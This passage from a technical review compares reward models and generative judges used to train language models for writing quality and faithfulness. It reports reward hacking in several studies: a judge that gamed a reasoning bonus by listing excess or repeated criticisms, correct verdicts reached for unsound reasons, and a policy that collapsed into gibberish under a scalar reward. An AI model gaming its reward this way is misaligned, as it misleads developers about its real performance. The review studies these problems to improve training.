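Two automatic evaluators scored the results. One was WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses a language model as its judge (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026, *LitBench*). The other was a scalar model that Alibaba had trained on human preferences between earlier responses to its 211 test requests. Jia and colleagues say the model's scores correlate strongly with human judgements, but give no figure.

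| Writer | WritingBench (out of 10) | Alibaba's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, generative judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, generative judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Training with the generative judge produced higher scores on Alibaba's evaluator from both starting points, but training with the scalar reward model produced higher scores on WritingBench. Jia and colleagues discount the scalar-trained model's WritingBench score of 8.87 because that model had begun to produce gibberish. They report no such collapse when training started from the fine-tuned model, where the scalar reward also led on WritingBench, though only by 0.09.

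Human evaluators compared Writing-R1 with two other models on 166 requests. They preferred it to the fine-tuned model it started from on 47 requests, preferred the fine-tuned model on 13 and judged the two equal on 106. They preferred it to the model trained with the scalar reward on 28 requests, preferred that model on 18 and judged the two equal on 120. The first difference is clear, but one as large as the second would arise by chance almost one time in five if the two models were equally good.

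The comparison also pairs the scalar reward with GRPO and the generative judge with BRPO, so either the reward or the training algorithm could explain a difference between the writers. Alibaba's evaluator gave higher scores to the writers trained with the judge that matched stored preferences less often, so accuracy on preference pairs may be a weak guide to how useful a judge is in training.

### Labels from screenwriters and from other models

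*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from a second Alibaba team, compares the two kinds of reward more directly. Its judge reads character profiles, the plot so far, an outline and two possible continuations of a story, then analyses both continuations and names the better one. The labels come from professional screenwriters, who chose between the continuations in more than 4,000 pairs but did not write down their reasons.

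Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasons. As in *Writing-Zero*, an example survived only if the model agreed with the human choice in both orders. About 1,400 did, which is roughly a third of the pairs and not far above the quarter that coin tosses would pass. The remaining pairs kept their human labels and went into reinforcement learning. The team added pairs without human labels, on which several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all chose the same continuation in both orders. On those pairs, the program checks whether the judge agrees with other models. (An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, which is hard to reconcile with the main account.)

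The reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the judge's confidence. The weight is 1.5 for a confident error or an unsure success, and 0.5 for a confident success. This is meant to stop the judge from overfitting to pairs it has already mastered. If a group has four correct verdicts, two unsure and two confident, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 1, so the confident verdicts get an advantage of −0.5.

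On 500 further pairs labelled by screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter judge matched the label 68.3% of the time, up from 63.1% before reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a scalar model of the same size 54.1%. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge reached 64.5%.

Li, Lei and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter story writer, using BRPO's random reference to turn comparisons into rewards of +1 and −1. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. They also preferred its stories in 62.7% of comparisons with a writer trained in the same way but with the scalar reward. This second result is better evidence for a generative judge than Alibaba's earlier comparison, because only the reward model changed. However, the scalar model was barely better than guessing.

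### Labels from dropped requirements

Screenwriters are expensive, and their labels depend on taste. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, avoid both problems by making one response worse on purpose. Their training method, WRL, starts from a request with several requirements. In one example, these include a rhetorical question, a numbered list, a set length and a particular closing sentence. One response answers the full request, and another answers a version with some requirements removed. The first response is labelled as better without anyone having to read either one.

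WRL's reward model is scalar, unlike the judges in the Alibaba studies. It scores a request $q$ with each response separately, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,a) - r(q,a_{\text{drop}})\big),$$

where $a$ answers the full request, $a_{\text{drop}}$ answers the shortened one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the full response pulls ahead.

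These labels measure how well a text follows instructions. A response written with fewer constraints could easily read better and still be labelled worse. A writer may also satisfy a dropped constraint by accident.

To check the reward model, Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write five responses to each request, with between zero and four requirements removed, and then had the reward model put them in order. The test is called W²Bench in the version published in July 2026, where it covers five kinds of writing task and seven types of requirement. In the earlier preprint, where it is called WEval, three annotators with computer science backgrounds recovered the exact order 79.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the 7-billion-parameter reward model and 78.7% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct prompted as a judge. The order is therefore fairly easy for people to see, which is not true of many literary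 preferences.

Training with the WRL reward model raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's WritingBench score, rescaled to 100 points, from 57.0 to 64.4. With an untrained copy of the same model as the judge, the score rose to 62.1, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the new labels. The WRL reward model produced smaller gains for Qwen3-8B (74.9 to 76.2) and Llama-3.1-8B (47.0 to 48.5).

### Labels from published writing

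In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) label texts by their origin. They remove a section from a good computer science paper, have a model write a replacement of about the same length, and label the human original as better. For stories, they use books by authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel winners, and for reference writing, they use Wikipedia articles that editors have rated highly.

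Ordinary judges often fail this test. The researchers, from Meta and several universities, used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges, and showed the judges every pair in both orders. The judges preferred the machine-written section over the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges instead scored sections against a rubric written by a language model, the machine-written section scored higher every time. If the published sections are better, training against such a judge would make a model's writing worse.

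Their remedy, RL-XAR, improves the instructions for writing rubrics without changing the judge's weights. One model writes a rubric for each section, and a judge scores the human and machine versions with it. Another model then revises the instructions, using the gap between the scores and the cases where the machine version scored higher. In a trial with sections from 13 papers, the human text's average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 over several rounds, and the machine text's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The early rubrics were checklists of the paper's content, which favoured sections that summarised the whole paper, while the later ones gave credit for leaving things out.

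The rubrics could learn to detect machine writing instead of bad writing. To test this, the researchers sorted human papers by quality and compared them with GPT-5.6's versions. The human papers led by 1.39 points in the best group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the weakest, as one would expect if the rubrics measured quality. But even the weakest group scored higher than GPT-5.6's versions, so the rubrics may partly reward text for being human. The label also depends on experts writing better than models, which may stop being true.

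Li, Jin and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, then had GPT-5.6 score the results on a scale where the human text gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The judge was new, but the rubrics for stories and Wikipedia were the ones used in training. For papers, each score is the lowest from three sets of rubrics, one of which was not used in training. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 for stories. The margins are wide, but the samples are small and the readers had designed the method. Since the comparison was with the untrained model, the results also do not show that RL-XAR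 beats training with an ordinary judge.

### Scalar and generative judges on different labels

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from Reddit, where users post stories in response to shared prompts. For each pair of stories, the label is which one got more upvotes. They required at least 10 upvotes per story and a difference of at least 25%, and used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, so its lead could not come from having had more time to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

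*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced another test, WritingPreferenceBench, which tries to measure taste alone by removing differences in objective quality. The next table compares its results with those of the studies that tested both kinds of judge.

| Study | Source of the label | Scalar model | Generative judge that reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, creative writing | Alibaba's recorded preferences | 64.7% | 57.5% |
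| Li, Lei and colleagues | Screenwriters' choices | 54.1% | 68.3% |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit upvotes | 78% | 72% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Subjective writing preferences | 52.7% | 81.8% |

Two studies favour each kind, and they differ in training data, model size and language. In LitBench, a generative judge that gave its verdict without reasoning also reached 78%, so the written reasons lowered accuracy. The judge had learned to write them by supervised fine-tuning on reasons from GPT-4.1, without reinforcement learning. The storytelling judge also began by imitating another model's reasons, but it gained a further 5 points from reinforcement learning.

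### How far readers agree

Disagreement among readers limits how often a judge can match their labels. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of readers prefer the same text. Two readers drawn at random then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a judge that always picks the text most readers prefer would match a single reader's label only 80% of the time. The storytelling judge's 68.3% could be close to the highest accuracy possible or well below it, depending on how often the screenwriters agree with each other.

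Studies differ on how much readers agree about writing quality. Li, Lei and colleagues cite recent work that found low agreement between annotators of creative writing. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which expert readers ranked prose and poetry with high agreement. Both findings can be true, because experts ranking a varied set of texts have an easier task than annotators choosing between two similar stories. Upvotes combine many readers' opinions, so LitBench's 78% measures agreement with a crowd and is weak evidence of how often two individuals agree.

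Fein and colleagues also ran a study with individual readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar model picked the best and worst for each prompt. The 46 crowd workers preferred the model's top pick only 56.4% of the time, even though each pair had the largest score difference for its prompt. Either the readers disagreed with one another or the model's scores did not match their preferences. Each pair had 10 to 13 readers, so the data could help separate these explanations, but Fein and colleagues report only how often readers agreed with the model. In the Alibaba evaluation, readers saw no difference between the two trained writers in 120 of 166 cases. Forcing a choice in those cases would have produced many nearly arbitrary labels.

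A reward model that predicts one group of readers' preferences also may not predict another's. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five other sets of writing preferences, mostly involving edited or machine-written text. It scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, close to chance.

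## Can one model judge both faithfulness and writing?

RL4HS and *Writing-Zero* each trained a judge for one quality. Yu and colleagues trained a single model for both, the Hallucination-Aware Generative Reward Model (HA-GRM). They started from Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters. For faithfulness, HA-GRM decides whether a response contains a hallucination, then lists the unsupported passages. For writing, it picks the better of two responses, considering helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and completeness.

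The faithfulness labels come from RAGTruth's summaries and question-answering responses. Yu and colleagues left the data-to-text responses out of training but kept them in the test, which therefore also measures the judge's performance on an unfamiliar task. The writing preferences come from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark that includes 250 creative-writing prompts. Yu and colleagues do not say how many pairs they used or who chose the better text in each. They also use this benchmark to test the policies trained with the judge.

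### The two rewards

In both tasks, the judge earns one point for an answer that a program can read and up to one more for accuracy. If $S$ is the set of spans that annotators marked and $\hat{S}$ the set that the judge listed, the reward for a faithfulness answer is

$$r_h = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{span-F1}(S, \hat{S}) & \text{if the format is valid and the verdict is right} \\ 1 & \text{if only the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is invalid.} \end{cases}$$

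The reward for comparing two texts is

$$r_w = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the format is valid and the choice matches the label} \\ 1 & \text{if only the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is invalid.} \end{cases}$$

The next table applies the first formula to a clean response and to the flawed response from the earlier span-F1 example, where annotators marked characters 101 to 140.

| Response | Judge's answer | Verdict | Reward |
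|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "Hallucinated", quoting characters 111 to 160 | Right | 1.67 |
| Flawed | "Hallucinated", quoting only supported text | Right | 1 |
| Flawed | "Faithful", with an empty list | Wrong | 1 |
| Clean | "Faithful", with an empty list | Right | 2 |
| Clean | "Hallucinated", quoting any passage | Wrong | 1 |
| Either | Text that the program cannot read | None | 0 |

The reward of 2 depends on counting span-F1 as 1 when both lists are empty. Yu and colleagues do not define this case, but if span-F1 counted as 0, the judge would gain nothing by correctly passing a clean response.

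A correct "hallucinated" verdict earns 1, the same as a wrong verdict, if none of its quotations overlap the marked text, even though Yu and colleagues describe the span reward as an auxiliary to the verdict. When the judge's verdict agrees with its list of quotations, $r_h$ is the RL4HS reward plus 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the extra point cancels whenever every answer in the group is readable. HA-GRM therefore trains under the same imbalance that pushed Su and colleagues' judge towards empty lists, which may explain why HA-GRM lost recall.

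The writing reward is simpler than the one in *Writing-Zero*. It ignores how strongly the judge prefers one text over the other and does not correct for position bias.

The program never adds the two rewards together, because each prompt belongs to one task. GRPO also normalises rewards within each prompt's group, so writing does not get more weight just because a correct choice always earns the full 2 points. The balance between the two skills depends mainly on how many useful prompts of each kind the judge trains on.

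### Results on faithfulness

Yu and colleagues compared HA-GRM with the untrained Qwen3-4B, a version trained with SFT, and a version trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict. The first four numeric columns give F1 for judging whether a response contains a hallucination.

| 4B judge | Summaries | Question answering | Data-to-text (not in training) | All | Span-F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
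| Untrained | 65.76 | 54.67 | 85.41 | 74.58 | 37.33 |
| SFT | 66.10 | 70.48 | 65.09 | 66.37 | 44.58 |
| Verdict reward only | 69.02 | 66.47 | 83.71 | 77.40 | 44.43 |
| HA-GRM | 69.47 | 67.75 | 83.94 | 78.08 | 50.38 |

HA-GRM has the highest overall scores, but the SFT judge scores higher on question answering, including on span-F1 (61.26 against 53.63). The untrained model scores highest on the yes-or-no question for data-to-text responses.

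HA-GRM's lead of 11.7 points over SFT comes almost entirely from data-to-text. The reported percentages fit a test set with 204 flawed summaries and 160 flawed question-answering responses, out of 900 responses for each task. On summarization and question answering combined, the SFT judge caught 227 of the 364 flawed responses and raised 75 false alarms, while HA-GRM caught 228 and raised 72. Their combined F1 scores are nearly equal, at 68.2 for SFT and 68.7 for HA-GRM.

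Before fine-tuning, the model caught 86.09% of flawed data-to-text responses. It caught 52.33% after SFT, while HA-GRM, trained with reinforcement learning, caught 77.20%. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved this existing skill much better than SFT did, but it was no better at teaching the two tasks in the training data. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the SFT judge reasoned before answering, so the drop after SFT could come from a loss of reasoning or from fine-tuning on a narrower set of tasks.

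Adding the span reward raised span-F1 by almost 6 points but the yes-or-no F1 by only 0.7. It also made the judge slightly less likely to flag a response, with precision rising from 82.73 to 85.88 and recall falling from 72.72 to 71.58. A plausible reason is the same imbalance between the rewards for correct flags and correct passes, since it disappears when only the verdict is rewarded.

The 4B judges in *SOPO* scored higher on the same test set, with a yes-or-no F1 of about 84 and a span-F1 of about 60, but they had trained on all three tasks.

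### Fewer false alarms and more misses

HA-GRM's yes-or-no F1 is 3.5 points above the untrained model's, mainly because HA-GRM flags fewer responses. Training raised precision from about 69.3 to 85.88 and lowered recall from 80.67 to 71.58. The 69.3 is calculated from the untrained model's recall and its F1 of 74.58.

In question answering, the untrained model flagged 268 responses, of which 117 were flawed. HA-GRM flagged 147, of which 104 were flawed. Training therefore reduced false alarms by 108 and correct detections by 13.

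Unlike F1, which gives no credit for passing a sound response, balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed responses that the judge catches and the share of sound responses that it passes. By this measure, the improvement across all three tasks is smaller, from roughly 81% to 83%. A stricter prompt for the untrained model might have produced part of this shift, but Yu and colleagues do not report testing one.

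Larger models that were only prompted flagged far more responses. Qwen3-32B had a recall of 93.20 and a precision of 56.54, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had a recall of 98.71 and a precision of 44.97. Flagging every response would give a recall of 100 and a precision of about 35, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not very selective by RAGTruth's standard. As in Su and colleagues' comparison with o3, though, part of the gap between the prompted models and the trained judge may come from annotation conventions that only the trained judge had learned.

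### Error rates on summaries

HA-GRM's recall on summaries was 60.78%, which means it caught 124 of the 204 flawed ones. Its precision was 81.05%, so those 124 were 81.05% of all the summaries it flagged. It therefore flagged 153 in total, 29 of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries | 124 | 80 | 204 |
| Sound summaries | 29 | 667 | 696 |

The judge missed 80 of the 204 summaries that contained hallucinations (39%) and wrongly flagged 29 of the 696 that did not (4%). About one in nine of the 747 summaries it passed as faithful contained a hallucination.

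The low rate of false alarms matters more when the model writing the summaries hallucinates less. In RAGTruth's test set, 23% of summaries are flawed, so most flags are correct. Suppose a newer model hallucinates in only 5% of its summaries and the judge's error rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 summaries, 50 would be flawed. The judge would catch about 30 of them and wrongly flag about 40 of the 950 sound ones. More than half of its flags would be wrong, and the measured hallucination rate would be 7% instead of 5%.

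The error rates may well differ for newer models, and Yu and colleagues did not check HA-GRM against human labels on such models' output.

### The effect of adding writing preferences

To see whether the two skills interfere, Yu and colleagues also trained a judge on the faithfulness data alone. They tested pairwise judging on Auto-J, a set of human preferences.

| 4B judge | RAGTruth, yes-or-no F1 | Auto-J accuracy |
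|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.58 | 57.22 |
| Faithfulness data only | 78.41 | 57.31 |
| Faithfulness and writing data (HA-GRM) | 78.08 | 59.91 |

Adding the writing data lowered F1 on RAGTruth by 0.33 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy on Auto-J rose by 2.6 points.

Yu and colleagues' accuracy of 59.91% on the Auto-J test is hard to interpret because they do not say how they scored it. It would be poor for a choice between two texts, where a coin toss gets 50%, but the test also allows ties. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, built the test from 1,392 pairs of responses, 373 of which humans labelled as ties. They count a verdict as correct only if it matches the human label with the responses in both orders. Later researchers have scored the test in other ways.

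| Scoring method | Random guessing | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ties kept, verdict must be right in both orders | 11% | GPT-4: 62.3%; Auto-J's own 13B judge: 55.0% |
| Ties removed, accuracy averaged over both orders | 50% | GPT-4o: 78.6%; untrained Qwen2.5-7B: 73.8% |
| Ties removed, verdict must be right in both orders | 25% | GPT-4o: about 70%; untrained Qwen2.5-7B: about 56% |

The figures without ties come from *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *HARPO*. It reports each judge's accuracy averaged over both orders and how often the judge gave the same verdict in both. The last row follows from these two figures. For example, Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict on 34.9% of pairs. It was right in exactly one order on each of those, which contributed 17.45 points to its average of 73.8, so it was right in both orders on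 about 56% of pairs.

The middle method would make HA-GRM look weak, but it is the least likely because it would place the untrained Qwen3-4B more than 16 points behind the older Qwen2.5-7B. Scores with ties kept are closer to HA-GRM's. For example, *Prometheus 2* (2024) reports 58.41% for its larger judge with ties and 79.98% without.

HA-GRM may also have had to name a winner every time, with the ties left in the test. In that case it could not score above 73%, and an accuracy of 59.91% would mean that it chose correctly on about 82% of the pairs that had a winner. The 59.91% alone therefore doesn't show whether HA-GRM is a poor judge or a fairly good one.

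The gain from the writing data is also hard to interpret. It amounts to about 36 pairs if all 1,392 were used, and Yu and colleagues report only one judge of each kind, so another training run might give a different result. Auto-J covers 58 kinds of request, including coding and exam questions, so it is not mainly a test of writing, and Yu and colleagues do not report a separate score for creative writing.

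They also do not report a judge trained only on writing preferences, which would show whether adding faithfulness data makes a judge worse at assessing writing. The nearest evidence comes from Li, Sun and colleagues, who trained a judge both to compare pairs and to score single responses, with a written critique for each. It agreed with people about 55% of the time, roughly the same as a version trained only to name the better response. Combining the two formats therefore did not clearly reduce agreement, although that judge learned by imitating GPT-4 and not by reinforcement learning.

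### One score for several qualities

HA-GRM gives separate verdicts on faithfulness and writing, so developers can decide later how to combine them. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds the trade-off between the two into its labels. Five of its six authors had also worked on RAGTruth, and it uses the same three kinds of task.

For each prompt, they picked two of 12 language models at random and collected a response from each. OpenAI's o3 then compared the responses on four qualities: hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for question answering, attribution to sources. It was instructed to give the most weight to hallucination, then comprehensiveness. o3 judged each pair three times, and the majority decided which response was better overall. This produced 33,000 training pairs.

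The reward model trained on these pairs is a scalar model with 8 billion parameters and uses the same kind of training loss as the WRL reward model. Because it gives each response a single score, an improvement in one quality can make up for a decline in another.

In an invented example, each extra key point raises a summary's score by 0.6 and each invented detail lowers it by 1.0. A summary with two extra points and one invention would then score 0.2 higher than a faithful but less complete one. The predicted probability that o3 prefers the unfaithful summary is

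$$\sigma(0.2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55.$$

A policy trained on this score would learn to allow such inventions. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether the second summary lost because it was unfaithful or incomplete. To change the balance, developers would need new labels and a new reward model, whereas with HA-GRM they could change the rule that combines its verdicts. However, the scalar model takes less compute to run, because HA-GRM writes an assessment before each verdict.

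The labels also depend heavily on o3. When Su and colleagues tested o3 on RAGTruth, the annotators had not marked more than half of the text that o3 marked as unsupported. Choosing the better of two responses may be easier than marking unsupported text. Zhang, Song and colleagues had three people with journalism degrees compare 100 pairs from each task, and the majority choice matched o3's 81% of the time.

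On 1,500 test pairs, the reward model matched o3's choice 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model tested. It would probably agree with people less often. Given o3's 81% agreement with people, the reward model would match them on about 72% of pairs (0.859 × 0.81 + 0.141 × 0.19) if its disagreements with o3 are unrelated to o3's disagreements with people.

Zhang, Song and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. o3 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 87.7% of comparisons. When they trained with the best existing reward model instead, the figure was 71.9%. Because o3 also supplied the training labels, this comparison shows that the trained model moved towards o3's preferences, without separately showing whether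 its responses became more faithful.

They also tested the trained policy on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its score rose from 38.3 to 48.1 on HotpotQA and from 14.6 to 26.4 on MuSiQue. These gains depend less on o3's judgments, but the scores measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are faithful to the source.

As with HA-GRM, combining training data for different purposes appeared to do little harm. A reward model trained on 50,000 general preferences about chat, safety and reasoning matched o3 on 74.0% of the OpenGenAlign test pairs. Adding the 33,000 OpenGenAlign training pairs raised this to 86.0%, almost the same as training on those pairs alone. Average accuracy on the general RewardBench test went from 85.4% to 86.1%.

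## Does a correct verdict mean the judge reasoned soundly?

A judge that compares two texts has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess earns the reward half the time. Guessing the answer to a mathematics problem almost never works. Suppose a judge finds a sound reason on 40 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 60. It will be right on about 70 pairs, and about 30 of those correct verdicts (43%) will be luck. If a model solved 40 of 100 mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999 and guessed the other 60 at random, the guesses would add only 0.06 correct answers on average.

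When training rewards only the verdict, as in *Writing-Zero*, it also reinforces the poor reasons behind the judge's 30 lucky verdicts. Marked spans reduce this problem for faithfulness because the judge must quote what it objects to. In early 2026, three research groups measured how often judges reach the right verdict for bad reasons, then trained judges with a reward for good reasons.

### Comparing critiques with human ones

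*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences whose annotators also wrote down their reasons. In one illustration, an annotator prefers the first of two answers about the French Revolution because the second contains historical errors. The judge also prefers the first answer, but for its structure, and it calls both answers factually correct.

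Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judges' critiques with the human ones. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 44.2% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 (a public generative judge), 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The researchers also tested models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that correct answers with invalid working were extremely rare.

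"Flawed" here means that the critique did not match the human one, although a different point could also be valid. To check the measure, Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with 42 of their labels when it compared the main points of each critique with those of the human one, but with only 24 when it had no human critique to compare. The human critiques clearly help, but the sample is so small that the true rate of agreement with them could be from about 73% to 93%.

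Their reward adds a bonus for good reasons to the reward for the verdict:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda m & \text{if the verdict is right.} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the F1 overlap between the judge's main points and the annotator's exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A wrong verdict gets no bonus, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

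The judge learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers measured only its recall of the annotator's points, the judge wrote too many criticisms. When they used F1 instead, long training led the judge to repeat the same criticism, which raised the reward for reasons while the judge's verdicts got worse. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 mini to check for repetition before comparing the points.

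Most of the 164,000 training pairs had no human critique. For these, a scalar model called MetaRM, trained on the HelpSteer3 pairs, predicted the bonus. It had to keep learning as the judge changed, because a frozen copy became less accurate during training. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

The 7B judge averaged 63.4% on seven tests, compared with 61.6% for a judge trained on verdicts alone. (Wang, Wang and colleagues report 64.8% for the 7B judge, but their seven scores average 63.4%.) It scored 0.4 points higher than the verdict-only judge on LitBench and 2.0 points higher on WritingPreferenceBench.

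### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also used HelpSteer3, but had GPT-5 split each annotator's comments into separate reasons. Another language model matched these one to one with the judge's reasons, so that a single vague remark could not count as several matches. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of the human reasons it recovers. The strongest of the 19 models recovered only about 40%.

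In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Annotators noted that the worse response left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags. They also faulted the better response for omitting the idea of playing in advance. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the better response. However, o3 gave three of the annotators' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the emoji and clear labels.

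For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues score the judge's list by average precision, which gives more credit for matches near the top:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k \, I_k.$$

$H$ is the set of human reasons, $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match, $P_k$ at those positions is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the score is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75)/4 = 0.60. If the same three matches came third, fourth and fifth, the score would be (0.33 + 0.50 + 0.60)/4 = 0.36.

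Adding a reason to the end of the list raises the score if the reason matches and leaves it unchanged if it doesn't. If a tenth reason were the fourth match in the first example, the score would rise by 0.10, to 0.70. The formula therefore encourages long lists, as recall did for Wang, Wang and colleagues' judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of reasons for testing but not for training.

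They multiply the score by the verdict reward, which is 1 or 0. The next table compares this with adding a bonus, for an invented group of four answers with $\lambda = 1$. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage under GRPO.

| Judge's answer | Verdict only | Bonus added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matching reasons | 1, +1.00 | 2, +1.51 | 0.60, +1.73 |
| Right verdict, unrelated reasons | 1, +1.00 | 1, +0.30 | 0, −0.58 |
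| Wrong verdict (two answers) | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.90 | 0, −0.58 |

With the bonus, this judge still learns a little from its lucky verdict. Multiplication discourages the lucky verdict as strongly as a wrong one.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, the multiplied reward raised the average score on two judging benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14B judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30B judge. Its effect on the reasons depended on the subject. On HelpSteer3, the untrained judge recovered 25.1% of the human reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered this to 21.1%, while the multiplied reward raised it to 37.2%. On 207 creative-writing examples, the corresponding figures were 23.9%, 16.8% and 25.3%. For writing, then, the multiplied reward prevented the decline caused by verdict-only training but improved only slightly on the untrained judge.

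Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons in which the judge praised one text without comparing it with the other, from 17.8% to 62.0%. With the multiplied reward, the share fell to 0.05%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is pretending to share its developers' goals. But a judge that had learned a shortcut would produce the same results without pretending.

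### Counting correct verdicts with unsound reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted a correct verdict as unsound if the judge's reasons missed the decisive point in a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several annotators. Two other test sets contained only labels, so it was given the label and explained why the preferred text was better. Gemini 3 Pro also checked the judges' reasons against the references, with an F1 of 0.90 against human decisions on 53 cases.

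The next table shows some of the results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| RRM-32B, a public generative judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

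Gemini 3 Pro's low rate is unsurprising because it wrote the references and did the checking. The measured rates also depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro had unsound reasons for 12.4% of its correct verdicts in this study, less than half the 26.1% that Wang, Wang and colleagues found on the same dataset.

The R-Align reward is 1 if both the verdict and the reasons pass, and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward reduced unsound reasons, but more than a quarter of the 14B judge's correct verdicts still had them. Training on verdicts alone made the 14B judge's reasons worse, as in Wang, Liu and colleagues' study, but it hardly changed an 8B judge's rate of unsound reasons, which went from 45.8% to 44.6%.

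Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can justify the same preference, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models from different developers tend to agree with the references. Their argument is more convincing for factual errors than for stories, where one reader may object to the dialogue and another to the ending.

### Effects on the trained policies

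All three groups used their judges to train other models. The next table compares policies trained with a verdict-only judge to those trained with a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons.

| Study | Measure | Verdict-only judge | Judge also rewarded for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Share of comparisons won on Arena-Hard-v2.0 | 39.4% | 52.3% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard-v2.0, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
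| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard-v2.0, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Rewarding reasons did better in every comparison. In the first row, which compares the two policies head to head, all four language models that judged them preferred the one trained with the new judge, by 5 to 23 points. In the second row, the creative-writing gain is well outside the reported intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. Lai and colleagues' averages rose, but some individual scores fell. With the 8B judge, for example, the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 30.3 to 26.9.

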